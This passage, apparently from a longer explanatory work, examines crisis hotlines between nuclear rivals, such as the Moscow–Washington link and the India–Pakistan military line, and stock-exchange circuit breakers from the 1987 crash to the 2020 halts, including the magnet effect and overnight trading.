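On Friday 26 October, Khrushchev offered to send no more arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. According to the embassy's note in Khrushchev's *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), a messenger brought the letter to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy's telegram containing the translation is marked 7 p.m. (noon in Washington). Chang and Kornbluh (1998), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, record that the State Department received the first of four sections at 6 p.m. Washington time and the last at 9 p.m. Translation apparently took a little over two hours, and the whole text took another nine to arrive. In JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, the historian Serhii Plokhy says a diplomatic letter could take up to 24 hours, so this was not unusually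 slow.

The offer was out of date by 9 a.m. the next day, Saturday, when Radio Moscow began broadcasting a new message from Khrushchev, who now also wanted American missiles out of Turkey. The full text reached the White House on a news-monitoring service at 11:03. Kennedy did the same, giving his reply to the press that evening. On Sunday he answered Khrushchev's final acceptance from the radio version, explaining in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) that the official text "has not yet reached me".

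Broadcasting cut the delay to about two hours, but it made the messages public. Most of Kennedy's advisers thought that openly trading away the US missiles in Turkey could split NATO. So on Saturday evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met privately with the Soviet ambassador and told him that the missiles would be removed.

Military events moved faster than either method. On Saturday morning an American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed over eastern Siberia, and fighters from both countries took off. Kennedy's explanation to Khrushchev went out about thirty hours later. Around noon that Saturday, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba. Kennedy's advisers assumed that the Kremlin had ordered it, but Soviet commanders on the island had made the decision themselves. A direct line would have helped with the stray plane, but it might have helped less with the one over Cuba,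 because Khrushchev would first have had to find out what his officers had done.

### The link of 1963

A *hotline* is a permanent, tested communication link between governments or military commands, reserved for crises. The economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, each suggested one to American officials in 1958. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) describes how formal talks began in 1962 but stalled until the Cuban crisis made the need obvious. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August.

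The Moscow–Washington hotline, popularly imagined as a red telephone, connected teleprinters, machines that print typed messages sent down a wire. Its designers avoided voice because a leader on the telephone has to say something at once, and an interpreter may make a mistake. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (FAS, 1963), Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so the receiving side translated. According to Crypto Museum, this also left extra time to interpret a message correctly.

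The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012) reports that a Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable by accident, and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. The first American test message was "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back", followed by the numerals, and Moscow replied with a poetic description of its setting sun. Operators have tested the link every hour since, according to *In Case of Emergency*.

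In the Pentagon, two-person teams work eight-hour shifts under an officer who serves as presidential translator. They normally report to the general or admiral in charge of the command centre, but when a real message arrives they lock the doors and report directly to the president. The staff can receive, translate and deliver the message, but only the president can decide on a reply.

The 1963 memorandum obliges each government to keep the link running and to deliver messages promptly to its own leader, but it doesn't require either government to send or answer messages.

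### The wars of 1967 and 1973

The two governments first used the link in a crisis during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. For more than three weeks beforehand, while Egypt expelled UN troops and closed a strait to Israeli shipping, neither leader sent anything over the link, so it did nothing to prevent the war.

The hotline was fast once fighting began. The archive entry for Kosygin's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* (1967) shows that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara telephoned President Lyndon Johnson at 7:57 a.m. on 5 June to say that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wanted to communicate. Johnson replied to Kosygin at 8:57. McNamara had only just discovered that the link ended in the Pentagon, and he ordered it hastily connected to the White House.

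Simon and Simon count 19 messages between the leaders over six days. The most useful concerned the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June, killing 34 of the crew. Orders reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* sent armed aircraft from two carriers towards the ship. Soviet observers could have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson told Kosygin over the link what the planes were for, and Kosygin passed the explanation to Egypt. The planes could leave at once because Johnson could explain the flight while it was under way.

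Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the link to warn that the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military", unless Israel stopped. The leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours. Johnson's contained no counter-threat, though he moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, where Soviet naval crews would notice. The fighting ended that day. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to level-headed American officials, which seems fair, since the link would have carried an angry reply just as quickly.

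They also found that messages on the link moved faster than the governments at either end. On 6 June Soviet diplomats at the UN were still waiting for instructions while their premier was writing to Johnson, and a deputy foreign minister eventually phoned New York on an open line. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer arranged a lunch with an American official to gauge how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but events had moved on by the time they met.

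In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. War on the Rocks (2026) overstates the hotline's role in this war when it describes the United States as using it in both wars to prevent miscalculation. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, used it on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. But the next night he sent a much more dangerous message through his ambassador, saying that if the United States would not join him in sending troops to enforce the ceasefire, he might have to consider acting alone.

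A handful of American officials led by Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, met late that evening without President Richard Nixon. Shortly before midnight they raised the alert level of US forces worldwide. Some hours later they sent a reply in Nixon's name to the Soviet embassy. They wanted Moscow to notice the alert, so they had a reason not to play it down. Soviet leaders chose not to match the alert. The working link between the two heads of government had little effect that night, when Nixon took no part and his officials preferred to send a signal with their forces.

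### Three agreements that gave routine work to trained staff

The leaders' link was poorly suited to routine business, such as notice of a missile test or a complaint about a reckless ship's captain. Over the next two decades, Washington and Moscow wrote rules for such cases and assigned most of the cases to people who could handle them without involving a president.

Foreign ministers signed the agreement on accidental nuclear war on 30 September 1971, the same day as a plan to move the hotline to satellites. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and to try to make the weapon harmless. Each also promised to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each had to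 give advance notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

Urgent notices were to go mainly over the hotline, so leaders remained involved. The agreement removed the argument about whether to admit an accident, since both governments had settled that beforehand. Its weakness is that each government judges for itself whether an accident meets the condition about risk. NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 lasted about six minutes, which was hardly long enough to draft a notice and have it translated.

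**The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement.** American and Soviet warships had spent the 1960s shadowing each other, cutting across each other's bows and sometimes colliding. A captain who sees a gun turret swing towards him has seconds to decide what it means. The agreement, which the US Navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, dealt with this mostly by banning the gestures that look like an attack:

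- Ships may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships of the other navy, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Aircraft may not make mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
- Ships near each other use agreed signals, by flag, light or sound, to show what they are doing. A carrier can announce that it is about to launch aircraft, for example.
- Each side gives mariners notice, usually three to five days, of exercises that endanger ships or aircraft.

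The agreement sets no fixed minimum distance. Soviet negotiators wanted one, but the US Navy feared that ships would sail right up to any stated limit. Instead, it requires a ship on surveillance to stay far enough away to avoid a risk of collision, and lets the captain judge what distance is safe.

Under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, complaints go through naval attachés, and officers of the two navies meet every year to review them. This moved the work from foreign ministers to naval officers, who could discuss a near miss as a matter of seamanship. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Incidents became less frequent, though the agreement could not restrain a captain acting on orders. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters that Moscow claimed in the Black Sea. People who want a similar agreement for autonomous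 weapons now use the 1972 rules as a model.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. They opened in 1988 with their own satellite link. Duty officers work around the clock and exchange notices in set formats. The first notices were for missile launches covered by the 1971 agreement and some of the warnings to mariners, and later arms-control treaties added thousands more. An officer can send a launch notice without consulting a minister because the treaty already requires it, while leaders still make the decisions that no format covers.

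The arrangement has held up surprisingly well. In November 2024, Russia notified Washington through this channel about half an hour before firing a new medium-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice did not protect Dnipro, but American officers learned from it that the launch they were about to detect was not aimed at them.

Leaders still choose channels other than hotlines when they want a message to be taken seriously. eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* (2023) reports that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American officials warned directly, and sometimes in person, against using nuclear weapons.

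### Calls that China did not take

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. A direct telephone link had connected the two presidents since 1998, and the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers personally. Yet in the first hours he could not get those officers to take his calls.

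Something similar happened in 2023, even though a dedicated defence line was in place. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China refused. Its defence ministry later said that the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. This seemed backwards to American officials, because a crisis line is most useful when the atmosphere is bad.

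Part of the explanation is probably that a Chinese officer can't safely say anything until the Communist Party's leaders have settled a position, and they decide collectively and slowly. China's reluctance is also partly deliberate. Chinese officials have long objected to American surveillance flights and patrols near their coast, and they argue that a reliable hotline makes these safer for the United States and so encourages more of them. They have compared it to giving a seat belt to a driver who intends to speed. On this view, Washington should have to worry about what would follow a collision, because that worry might keep its aircraft away.

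The same argument came up about brakes in Trachtenberg's account of 1914. The Incidents at Sea agreement gives it some support, since American and Soviet ships kept following each other after 1972, but more safely. But the argument assumes that the danger deters the Americans, and their patrols continued after 2001 and after 2023. China's silence left both sides exposed to another accident, and it also deprives China of the chance to learn what the Americans intend.

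China does answer some calls. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called General Li Zuocheng because intelligence suggested that the Chinese feared an American attack, and assured him that none was coming. Milley later had to defend this to a Senate committee, and testified that the defence secretary's staff had known of his calls to Li. Officers who reassure a rival may have to account for it at home, which gives cautious officers another reason not to answer.

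### The case for and against confidence-building measures

Hotlines, notifications and rules for encounters at sea are *confidence-building measures*, usually voluntary steps that lower the risk of war by misunderstanding. According to War on the Rocks, rivals can agree on such measures even when arms control is impossible, because the measures don't change the balance of power or limit weapons. When a government stops following an established practice, the others also get some warning.

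The modesty of these measures also causes their weaknesses. Most have no verification or penalty, so a government can drop them when they become inconvenient. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Officials can also start to judge negotiations by the number of meetings held instead of the dangers avoided.

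These measures help governments that want to avoid a war but might blunder into one. They would not have stopped the governments of 1914 that Copeland describes as wanting war. Outsiders seldom know which kind of government they are dealing with, and a teleprinter costs very little, so the case for a hotline is strong even if its expected effect is small.

### India and Pakistan, 10 May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India fired missiles at what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, two weeks after gunmen had killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-held Kashmir. Both countries have nuclear weapons. By the early hours of 10 May each was striking the other's air bases.

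The two armies have a hotline between their directors-general of military operations, who run day-to-day operations. Their staffs normally speak every week, and in 2021 the two directors used the line to renew a ceasefire in Kashmir. The hotline didn't help on 7 May. India's director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said he tried to explain the first strikes to his counterpart and that Pakistan brusquely turned him down, promising a severe response.

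India's foreign ministry later published its own timetable for 10 May, in Indian time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37 | Pakistan's High Commission in Delhi asks for a call between the two directors; Pakistan has technical trouble connecting the hotline |
| 15:35 | Major General Kashif Abdullah of Pakistan speaks to Ghai |
| 17:00 | Both sides are to stop firing on land, at sea and in the air |

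Arranging the call took almost three hours, and the agreed time was less than an hour and a half after the call began. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the firing then died down. The directors spoke again on 12 May and agreed to consider reducing troops near the border.

President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did, and said that the United States had mediated it during a long night of talks. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that India and Pakistan would discuss a broad set of issues at a neutral site. Pakistan's prime minister thanked Trump. India denied both points, saying that the two armies had settled the matter directly and that no wider talks had been agreed. India had a strong reason to deny mediation, since it has refused it over Kashmir for decades, while Pakistan had a reason to affirm it because it wants outsiders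 involved. Pakistan's military spokesman also denied that Pakistan had asked for a ceasefire. He said that it had answered an earlier Indian request only after it had retaliated and foreign governments had intervened.

These accounts are largely compatible. American officials telephoned both governments, and their pressure may have helped each decide to stop fighting. The generals then set the time and terms, which foreign mediators could not have passed down to artillery units. Using the military line also let India present the result as a technical arrangement between soldiers and stop without conceding that anyone had mediated.

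### What a line needs besides a cable

The failures above had little to do with hardware. The person who answers needs authority to say something, or quick access to someone who has it. The rest of the government has to keep up with the exchange, which Soviet diplomats in New York could not do in 1967. Agreeing in peacetime on what the two sides will report also helps a great deal, because a duty officer can then send that information while leaders are still arguing.

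Hourly tests, weekly calls and yearly meetings of naval officers make contact routine, so that a call in a crisis does not look like weakness. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to build the same routine around the incident line for AI that American officials announced in September 2026.

Finally, the receiver needs a way to check what he reads, as the emperors' telegrams of 1914 showed. In June 1967 Arab governments claimed that American carrier planes had joined Israel's attack, and Soviet newspapers repeated the claim. Johnson wrote to Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". The Soviet government checked with its ships that were following the carriers, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press.

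## Trading halts on stock exchanges

In July 1914, as each exchange closed, its sellers moved to the next one still open. American stock exchanges now avoid this by halting trading together. They do this with a *circuit breaker*, a rule that stops activity for a fixed time once a measurement crosses a threshold. The exchanges agree on the rule years in advance, and computers apply it within seconds. Prices then can't move for some minutes, which gives traders time to find out whether anything has happened that justifies the fall.

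### The crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. Part of the selling followed a fixed rule. Under a strategy called portfolio insurance, pension funds and other institutions sold stock-index futures (contracts on the later value of an index) as prices fell, and sold more if they fell further. These sales took place in Chicago, and traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the selling to New York. Buyers withdrew, some shares did not open for hours, and many dealers stopped answering their telephones.

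President Ronald Reagan asked a commission under Nicholas Brady, a former senator, to find out what had gone wrong. It reported on 8 January 1988, after 60 days of work, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The commission argued that trading had in effect halted haphazardly in October as the markets ran out of buyers (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). It preferred planned halts, coordinated between New York and Chicago, to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". It also wanted a single federal agency to oversee the financial markets. Traders generally thought its ideas too radical, according to Associated Press' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). Congress never created the agency, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) still regulates shares while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates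 futures.

A group of senior officials then proposed halting trading after the Dow fell 250 points. Robert Kirby, a fund manager who had served on Brady's commission, thought this was much too late. He suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility* that trading stop for 15 minutes after a 100-point fall, so that halts would become routine. This was a good argument, for the same reason that operators test the Moscow hotline every hour. But the SEC approved the higher threshold on 19 October 1988, exactly a year after the crash. Trading would stop for one hour after a 250-point fall and for two hours after a 400-point fall, then equal to 12% and 19%.

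Nine years passed without a market-wide halt. In July 1990 the Dow recovered 60 points after triggering some narrower trading restrictions, and newspapers called the restrictions a success. Moser (1990), in *Circuit breakers*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, doubted that a rise in prices afterwards was good evidence that they had worked. On 14 October 1997 Susan Phillips, a governor of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in *Circuit Breakers* (Phillips, 1997) that nobody had any experience of restarting trading after a market-wide halt, because there had never been one.

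By 1997, share prices had risen so much since 1988 that a fixed drop in points was a much smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the thresholds for halting trading to 350 and 550 points early that year, but these were still too low. On 27 October, the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow fell another 200 points and reached the second threshold at 3:30, which closed the market for the day.

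Hardly anyone thought the halts had been necessary. SEC staff found that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign that buyers had run out. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%.

### Fifteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The 1998 thresholds were still in place on 6 May 2010, when the American market had the best-known *flash crash*, a steep fall and recovery within minutes. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. By mid-afternoon, sellers were having difficulty finding buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), written for the CFTC.

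The official account is CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, which trades on the Chicago exchange CME. All times are in New York:

- **2:32 p.m.** A large investor starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it owns. The program aims for 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute and takes no account of price or time.
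- **2:32 to 2:41.** High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, take many of the contracts.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** They begin to sell what they have bought, and the price drops by about 3%. Because trading volume is rising, the investor's program sells faster.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth among themselves. They trade over 27,000 in these 14 seconds but add only about 200 to their holdings. By now the E-Mini has fallen more than 5% since 2:41.
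- **2:45:28.** CME's system, which detects when a chain of automatic orders is about to push the price too far, stops E-Mini trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon starts to rise. The investor's program continues selling until about 2:51, into a rising market.

An earlier sale of this size by the same investor had taken more than five hours, with people choosing some of the trades by hand and taking the price into account. This time the program finished in 20 minutes. The program was a predelegation with a badly chosen trigger, because it counted panic trading among other firms as volume and sold more as volume rose. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that by 2:45:28 standing orders to buy SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level.

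Exchanges had no common pause for individual shares, and many shares kept falling after the E-Mini began to recover. Trading firms had built limits into their own systems, which stopped trading after the fast drop while staff checked for errors. Each firm's decision was sensible, but together these decisions removed the buyers, much as Brady's commission had described. Some shares traded at a penny. The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that it closed down 348.

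The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% threshold. Under the 1998 rule, a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would not have stopped trading anyway.

After the close, the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the crash. Exchanges can undo mistakes like this, an option that designers of military circuit breakers don't have. But the cancellations cost money for anyone who had bought a share at an absurd price and already resold it. Assigning responsibility took much longer. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty, though how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

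### What a pause can do

The five-second pause interrupted a loop between programs, though it was too short for anyone to investigate the crash. In a later version of the pause, described in CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, customers can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. This gives new buyers time to add their orders before the next sale pushes the price down again.

A longer halt also gives people time to look for news that would explain the fall, telephone clients who might want to buy, and withdraw orders that they or their programs entered by mistake. Exchanges then reopen trading in each share with an auction, which collects the waiting orders and finds one price at which as many as possible can trade. A large sell order can then be matched with all the waiting buy orders at once instead of using them up one by one.

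CME Group argued that its pause caused the recovery, because futures and shares moved almost in tandem until the pause, and then only shares kept falling steeply. In SEC (2010) slides from a joint meeting with the CFTC, the rebound also begins at the pause. CME had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Moser's caution about rises after a halt also applies. Still, the comparison between two markets that followed the same companies is better evidence than newspapers had in 1990, and the explanation fits what the programs were doing.

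### The rule since 2012

After the flash crash the exchanges rewrote the market-wide rule. It now compares the S&P 500 with its closing value on the previous day:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | From 9:30 a.m. until 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | All trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% (Level 2) | All trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

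Levels 1 and 2 can each stop trading only once a day. The 3:25 cut-off leaves time for a normal close at 4 p.m.

The halt on Thursday 12 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, shows how the rule works. The S&P 500 had closed on Wednesday at 2,741.38. Multiplying that figure by 0.93, 0.87 and 0.80 gives Thursday's three halt levels of 2,549.48, 2,385.00 and 2,193.10 (People's Pundit Daily, 2020). From 9:30 a.m. a computer compared the index with these levels once a second. At 9:35:44 the index fell through 2,549.48 and trading stopped. Reopening auctions began at 9:50:44. The index recovered a little, then fell to a low of about 2,479. Trading did not halt again, because Level 1 had already triggered its one halt for the day and Level 2 was still 94 points away. If the index had reached Level 2 at 3:24 p.m., trading would have stopped until 3:39, but if it had done so at 3:26, trading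 would have continued.

Individual shares have their own price limits, known as limit up-limit down. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the original widths as 5% either side of the recent price for shares in the S&P 500 and some other heavily traded securities, and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the last five minutes, for example, they can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, the share's home exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes. The limits were at first twice as wide near the open and the close, but in February 2020 the exchanges removed this exception for some shares.

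The single-share limits would have prevented trades at a penny in 2010. They are also a better response than a market-wide halt when somebody types an extra zero into one order.

### August 2015: the index used Friday's prices

On 24 August 2015, American share prices dropped sharply at the open after steep falls in China. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the summary of an SEC staff study, reports that SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 itself would have triggered a market-wide halt, but the published index never fell more than 5.2%, so no such halt occurred.

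The index was wrong because it used prices only from each share's home exchange. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices, although their shares were already trading at much lower prices on other exchanges. The rule's designers had chosen a sensible trigger but hadn't foreseen that the index would be out of date on the volatile days the rule was meant for. The index provider later began using prices from all exchanges.

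The single-share limits stopped trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes an SEC official who said that more than 80% of the halts involved exchange-traded products, mostly funds like SPY whose shares trade on an exchange. Normally, professional traders keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper. But many of the underlying shares were paused or had not yet opened, so these traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth, and many stopped trading it. The fund's price then fell to its own limit. An analysis on Hedge Fund Alpha notes that the limits were designed for trouble in one share at a time, and their designers had not necessarily expected hundreds of pauses at once.

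*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by Gerig and Murphy, traces the pauses to a jump in trading volume and a withdrawal by the firms that usually supply buy and sell orders. Both would have moved prices even without any limits, so the pauses were not to blame for all of the disruption. But they probably prolonged the confusion, since each one removed a price that traders needed in order to value something else.

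### March 2020: four halts in eight trading days

The market-wide rule of 2012 first came into use in the pandemic. The figures below come from the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and their advisers, and show falls from the previous close:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
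| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The rule worked very well mechanically. On each of the four days, NYSE staff opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index reached 7%. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every share in the S&P 500 had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The faults were small. About 5,000 option trades went through after the halts had begun, and the options exchanges cancelled them. CME's staff stopped futures trading by hand when they heard the announcement on the call, which took about a minute.

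The MWCB Working Group thought the halts appeared to have calmed the market, because quoted prices fluctuated less after trading resumed. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the rule permanent, notes that three of the four halts came within six minutes of the open, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Share prices also usually move most in the first part of the morning and then settle down, with or without a halt. The SEC concluded that the halts had done no apparent harm and that the evidence of a calming effect was inconclusive, which seems right given that there were only four halts.

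The halts were also too short for governments or central banks to decide anything, though fifteen minutes was long enough for traders to check the news. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates close to zero on Sunday 15 March, when the exchanges were closed, and announced a lending facility for short-term debt markets two days later.

### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt may also cause some of the selling that the halt is supposed to stop, which is called the *magnet effect*. If the index is down 6.5% and trading stops at 7%, a fund manager who planned to sell shares this afternoon may sell now, because a halt would make her wait and the price may be lower when trading resumes. If enough people do the same, they push the index down to 7% and trigger a halt, when the fall might otherwise have ended at 6.5%.

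In January 2016, China's stock exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved by 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5%, and the fall reached 7% within a few minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, both halts came within the first half hour of trading. That evening, after four trading days, the Chinese securities regulator suspended the rule. It said the rule was not the main cause of the falls but had a certain magnet effect.

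China's market had other reasons to fall that week. The currency was weakening, and a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. But these don't explain very well why the market hit the second threshold so soon after the first on both days.

Because of China's experience, an advisory subcommittee to the SEC recommended in 2016 that the American Level 1 threshold be raised from 7% back to 10%. The effect is also plausible in theory. As MIT Sloan describes it, "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", by Hui Chen and co-authors, models the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Prices are generally lower with one, even before it halts trading. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that circuit breakers look better in models where some traders know more than others, because a pause gives the less informed time to catch up.

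The evidence from March 2020 mostly counts against a strong magnet effect at the 7% threshold. On 11 March the index was down 6.07% at one point but did not reach 7%. On 16 March it was down 12.18%, within a percentage point of the Level 2 threshold, but fell no further. The MWCB Working Group concluded that neither threshold had acted as a magnet, and the one member who had also sat on the 2016 subcommittee agreed. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), summarised in a WFE press release, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. This finding deserves some caution because WFE is the exchanges' trade body. The Golub Center, however, thought that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold, though it also cites NYSE's finding that the market settled near 7% on three of the four days.

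These results may conflict less than they seem to. The two thresholds were two percentage points apart in China and about 2.6 points apart in New York on 27 October 1997. In both cases the second halt ended trading for the day, so a seller who had just come out of the first had good reason to fear being locked in overnight. Many people in the industry later suspected that this design had added to the selling in New York after the first halt. Under the present American rule, Levels 1 and 2 are six points apart, and Level 2 stops trading for only another 15 minutes. The magnet effect is probably real, but keeping thresholds far apart and halts short can weaken it a lot.

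The exception is Level 3, which closes the market until the next day. It is triggered by a 20% fall in the S&P 500, and the index has not come near that in one day since the rule began. If the index were down 18% at noon, sellers would have strong reasons to sell before trading stopped.

### Who writes and reviews the rules

The exchanges write the halt rules, a role American law gives them as "self-regulatory organizations". An exchange files each change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves or rejects it. The president appoints the SEC's commissioners, and the Senate confirms them. So when a computer stops the market at 9:35:44, it applies a decision that accountable people made in public years earlier, during a calm period.

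The process is slow, but it has added safeguards to the rule. The 2012 rule began as a pilot and remained one for almost ten years. When NYSE asked in July 2021 to make it permanent, the SEC objected that the proposal included no continuing check on whether the thresholds still made sense and didn't require NYSE to take part in tests. NYSE amended the proposal. The exchanges must now send the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt and review the rule after any market fall of more than 5%. The S&P 500 fell about 6% on 4 April 2025, after President Donald Trump announced new tariffs, which was enough to require a review but not to halt trading.

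Exchanges can also change their rules quickly when they have prepared beforehand. On 16 March 2020, the day of the third halt, NYSE filed a change to how trading would resume after a Level 3 closure, and the SEC published the filing a week later (SEC, 2020). A rehearsal in 2019 had shown that the exchanges planned to reopen in different ways.

The arrangement's two weaknesses are that the industry largely judges its own rule and the public hardly takes part. The advisers on the 2021 review came from six firms, including BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley, and the SEC received no comments on the proposal to make the rule permanent. The arrangement still seems reasonably sound, because the advisers knew the subject very well and the SEC rejected their most favourable conclusion. But it depends on the SEC having enough staff who can check the exchanges' statistics.

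The market reopens automatically after a Level 1 or 2 halt. This is the reverse of positive control, under which bombers turned back unless someone ordered them to continue. Automatic reopening is a good default for most falls because investors need to be able to sell. A longer closure requires a decision. The SEC can suspend trading on all exchanges for up to 90 days if the president doesn't object, and the exchanges can agree to stay shut, as they did in September 2001.

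### Night trading and AI

The halts are designed for daytime trading. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), Level 1 and Level 2 halts can begin only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. Share trading is now spreading into the night. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, that planned to trade 23 hours each weekday, and in March 2025 Nasdaq announced plans to trade around the clock on weekdays from the second half of 2026.

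A crash at 3 a.m. would fall outside those hours. Extending them would be difficult because the index needs current prices, and many of the 500 companies trade rarely or not at all at night. This problem resembles the fault of August 2015. A 7% fall "from the previous close" also means less if trading is nearly continuous. Futures offer a partial model, since they have traded at night for years with their own limits. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, praises the coordination between exchanges in March 2020, but only for regular hours. On three of the four days, the E-Mini had hit its overnight limit of 5% before the share market opened, so traders could not see how much further it would have fallen. CME has since widened that limit to 7%, to match Level 1. It also reopens futures five minutes before the end of a share-market halt, so that the auctions have a current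 price to use.

The three levels are public before the market opens, so an AI trading program that learns from past prices could discover that selling just above one of them is profitable if enough other programs do the same. This might make the magnet effect stronger than it was among traders in 2020. Firms that use similar models might also withdraw from the market together, as firms did in 2010.

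A 15-minute halt helps only if somebody uses it to think. It does no good if a program waits and then resumes the same selling. Current rules require the largest trading firms to take part in a yearly test and confirm that they can receive the halt message and send orders when trading resumes. The test doesn't check whether a person has looked at those orders first. Adding that check would be a small change, and the exchanges already have a procedure for making it.

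## Emergency lending in 2008 and the vote in Congress

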